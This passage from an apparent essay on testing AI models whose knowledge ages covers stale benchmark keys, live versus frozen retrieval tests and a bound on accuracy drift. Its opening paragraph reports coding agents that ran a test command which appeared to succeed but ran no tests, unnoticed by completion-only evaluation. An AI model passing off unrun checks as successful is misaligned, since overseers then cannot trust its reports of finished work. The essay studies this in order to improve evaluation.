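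Many software projects include a file of instructions for coding agents, and these files go out of date too. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes agents that followed an outdated instruction to run a test command that seemed to succeed but ran no tests. The study detected no difference in how many tasks the agents completed, so an evaluation that recorded only whether agents completed their tasks would have missed the problem.

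### What this does to tests

The answer keys used to test a model's knowledge can go out of date, as its memory can. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five widely used sets of questions against the web in July 2025. Among the questions whose answers can change, between 24% and 64% had an outdated answer in the key. One key from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. On one set, GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 24% of these questions. The exact figures are uncertain because the automated search for current answers was right only about 90% of the time.

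An outdated answer key distorts comparisons between models as well as their individual scores. A model that answers from an equally old memory keeps its score, while a model that searches loses more points each month, so the better system seems to be getting worse if only the scores are considered.

Hu and colleagues had the same difficulty with questions chosen because their answers change quickly. They reviewed the answers marked wrong for their two best systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and set aside the cases in which the answer key was at fault. In 76% of those cases, the correct answer had changed since the key was written, and in another 10% the reference page no longer supported the key's answer. The two systems had about 94 answers marked wrong between them, but the failure analysis seems to cover only 44. If faulty keys and faulty grading account for the rest, about half of the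 recorded errors were not the systems' errors.

A live test isn't repeatable even after the key is corrected, because the search results will have changed by the next run and each run also varies by chance. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues measured how many runs it takes to find the item that a system most often puts first. Eight runs were almost always enough when one item led by at least 40 percentage points. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs found the leader only about half the time, and 25 runs found it about 60% of the time. Questions near a tipping point, where a small change in the evidence matters most, are therefore the hardest to measure.

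Frozen retrieval makes a test repeatable by fixing R_t at a single date. Researchers can then compare models fairly and trace each error to a particular page. But a frozen test does not measure how often later searches will return the pages that cause errors, and it cannot cover kinds of page that did not exist when the results were saved.

A tester can use the formula to combine the two. The tester sorts contexts into kinds, such as those with a fresh page, those with only old pages and those with no search, and measures accuracy on each kind with frozen tests. A small live sample then shows how common each kind is now. Multiplying each kind's accuracy by its share and adding the results gives an estimate of current accuracy, as in the illustration. The tester has to repeat only the live sample regularly.

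### Do fixed weights justify trust in past tests?

This method depends on past measurements of P(y|q,c) remaining valid, and there is a good argument that they do, because the weights don't change. If a model accepted genuine announcements of new chief executives in 95% of last year's cases, the same weights will process this year's announcements, which read much the same. Testers can also construct situations that are rare on the web, such as a forged press release beside a real one, and measure the model's response in advance.

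The argument can be made exact. Let D be the distance between the contexts on two dates s and t:

D = ½ Σ_c |R_t(c|q) − R_s(c|q)|.

If the correct answer is the same on both dates, accuracy cannot differ by more than D. In the illustration, the model searched in 90% of cases. In those cases, fresh pages rose from 50% to 95% of the result sets, so D is 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41. Accuracy changed by 26 percentage points, which is within the limit of 41.

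However, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. If contexts count as the same only when they match word for word, almost every context next month will be one that no tester has tried, so D is close to 1 and the limit excludes nothing. The limit becomes useful only after the tester has grouped contexts into kinds and assumed that the model treats new members of a kind like the old ones. Fixed weights do not guarantee that it will, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that even a slight rewording of the prompt can greatly change how much a model relies on memory. The web can also produce new kinds of context, or many more of the redated and forged pages that misled models in TREK's tests.

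The argument assumes that the weights stay the same, but only someone who runs the model or has downloaded its weights can check this. A company can replace the model behind a product name or send some questions to a smaller one. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the variation they measured came from retrieval, the model, routing or experiments by the companies. It is similarly unclear why ChatGPT changed its answer about Nicolás Maduro's capture.

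The opposing view starts from events that nobody can put into a test beforehand. If a tester had shown a model an invented report of Maduro's capture in December 2025, before it happened, the test would have counted a denial as correct. A month later, denying nearly the same text was an error. Keeping the model's behaviour fixed would not have prevented that error, because the capture had made the behaviour wrong.

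On this view, the tester may also group contexts differently from the model. A tester would class a search result from 2026 as an ordinary news report, but a model with date disbelief may class it as fiction or as a test. Earlier tests on news from before the model's cutoff would not have revealed the problem, because it appears only when the model sees later dates.

This objection is correct about single events, but testers can do more in advance than it suggests. They can use events that they already know about but that are missing from the model's weights. Several months of real events have usually passed between a model's cutoff and its release, and each comes with genuine pages and a known outcome. The changed facts that Walters and colleagues collected are a sample of this kind. Testers can also set the date in the prompt a year or two ahead and check whether the model's output disputes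 it, although they cannot supply the pages that will exist by then.

Such tests are good evidence that a model will handle next month's routine changes, such as appointments, transfers and new versions of a library, about as well as it handled those of the last few months, provided that the search tool still finds the relevant pages. They are much weaker evidence of how it will handle an event unlike any in the sample, or how it will perform two years past its cutoff if the sample covers only the first eight months. Testers can reduce the second uncertainty by adding each month's events to the test as they happen and checking whether errors become more common as more time passes after the cutoff.
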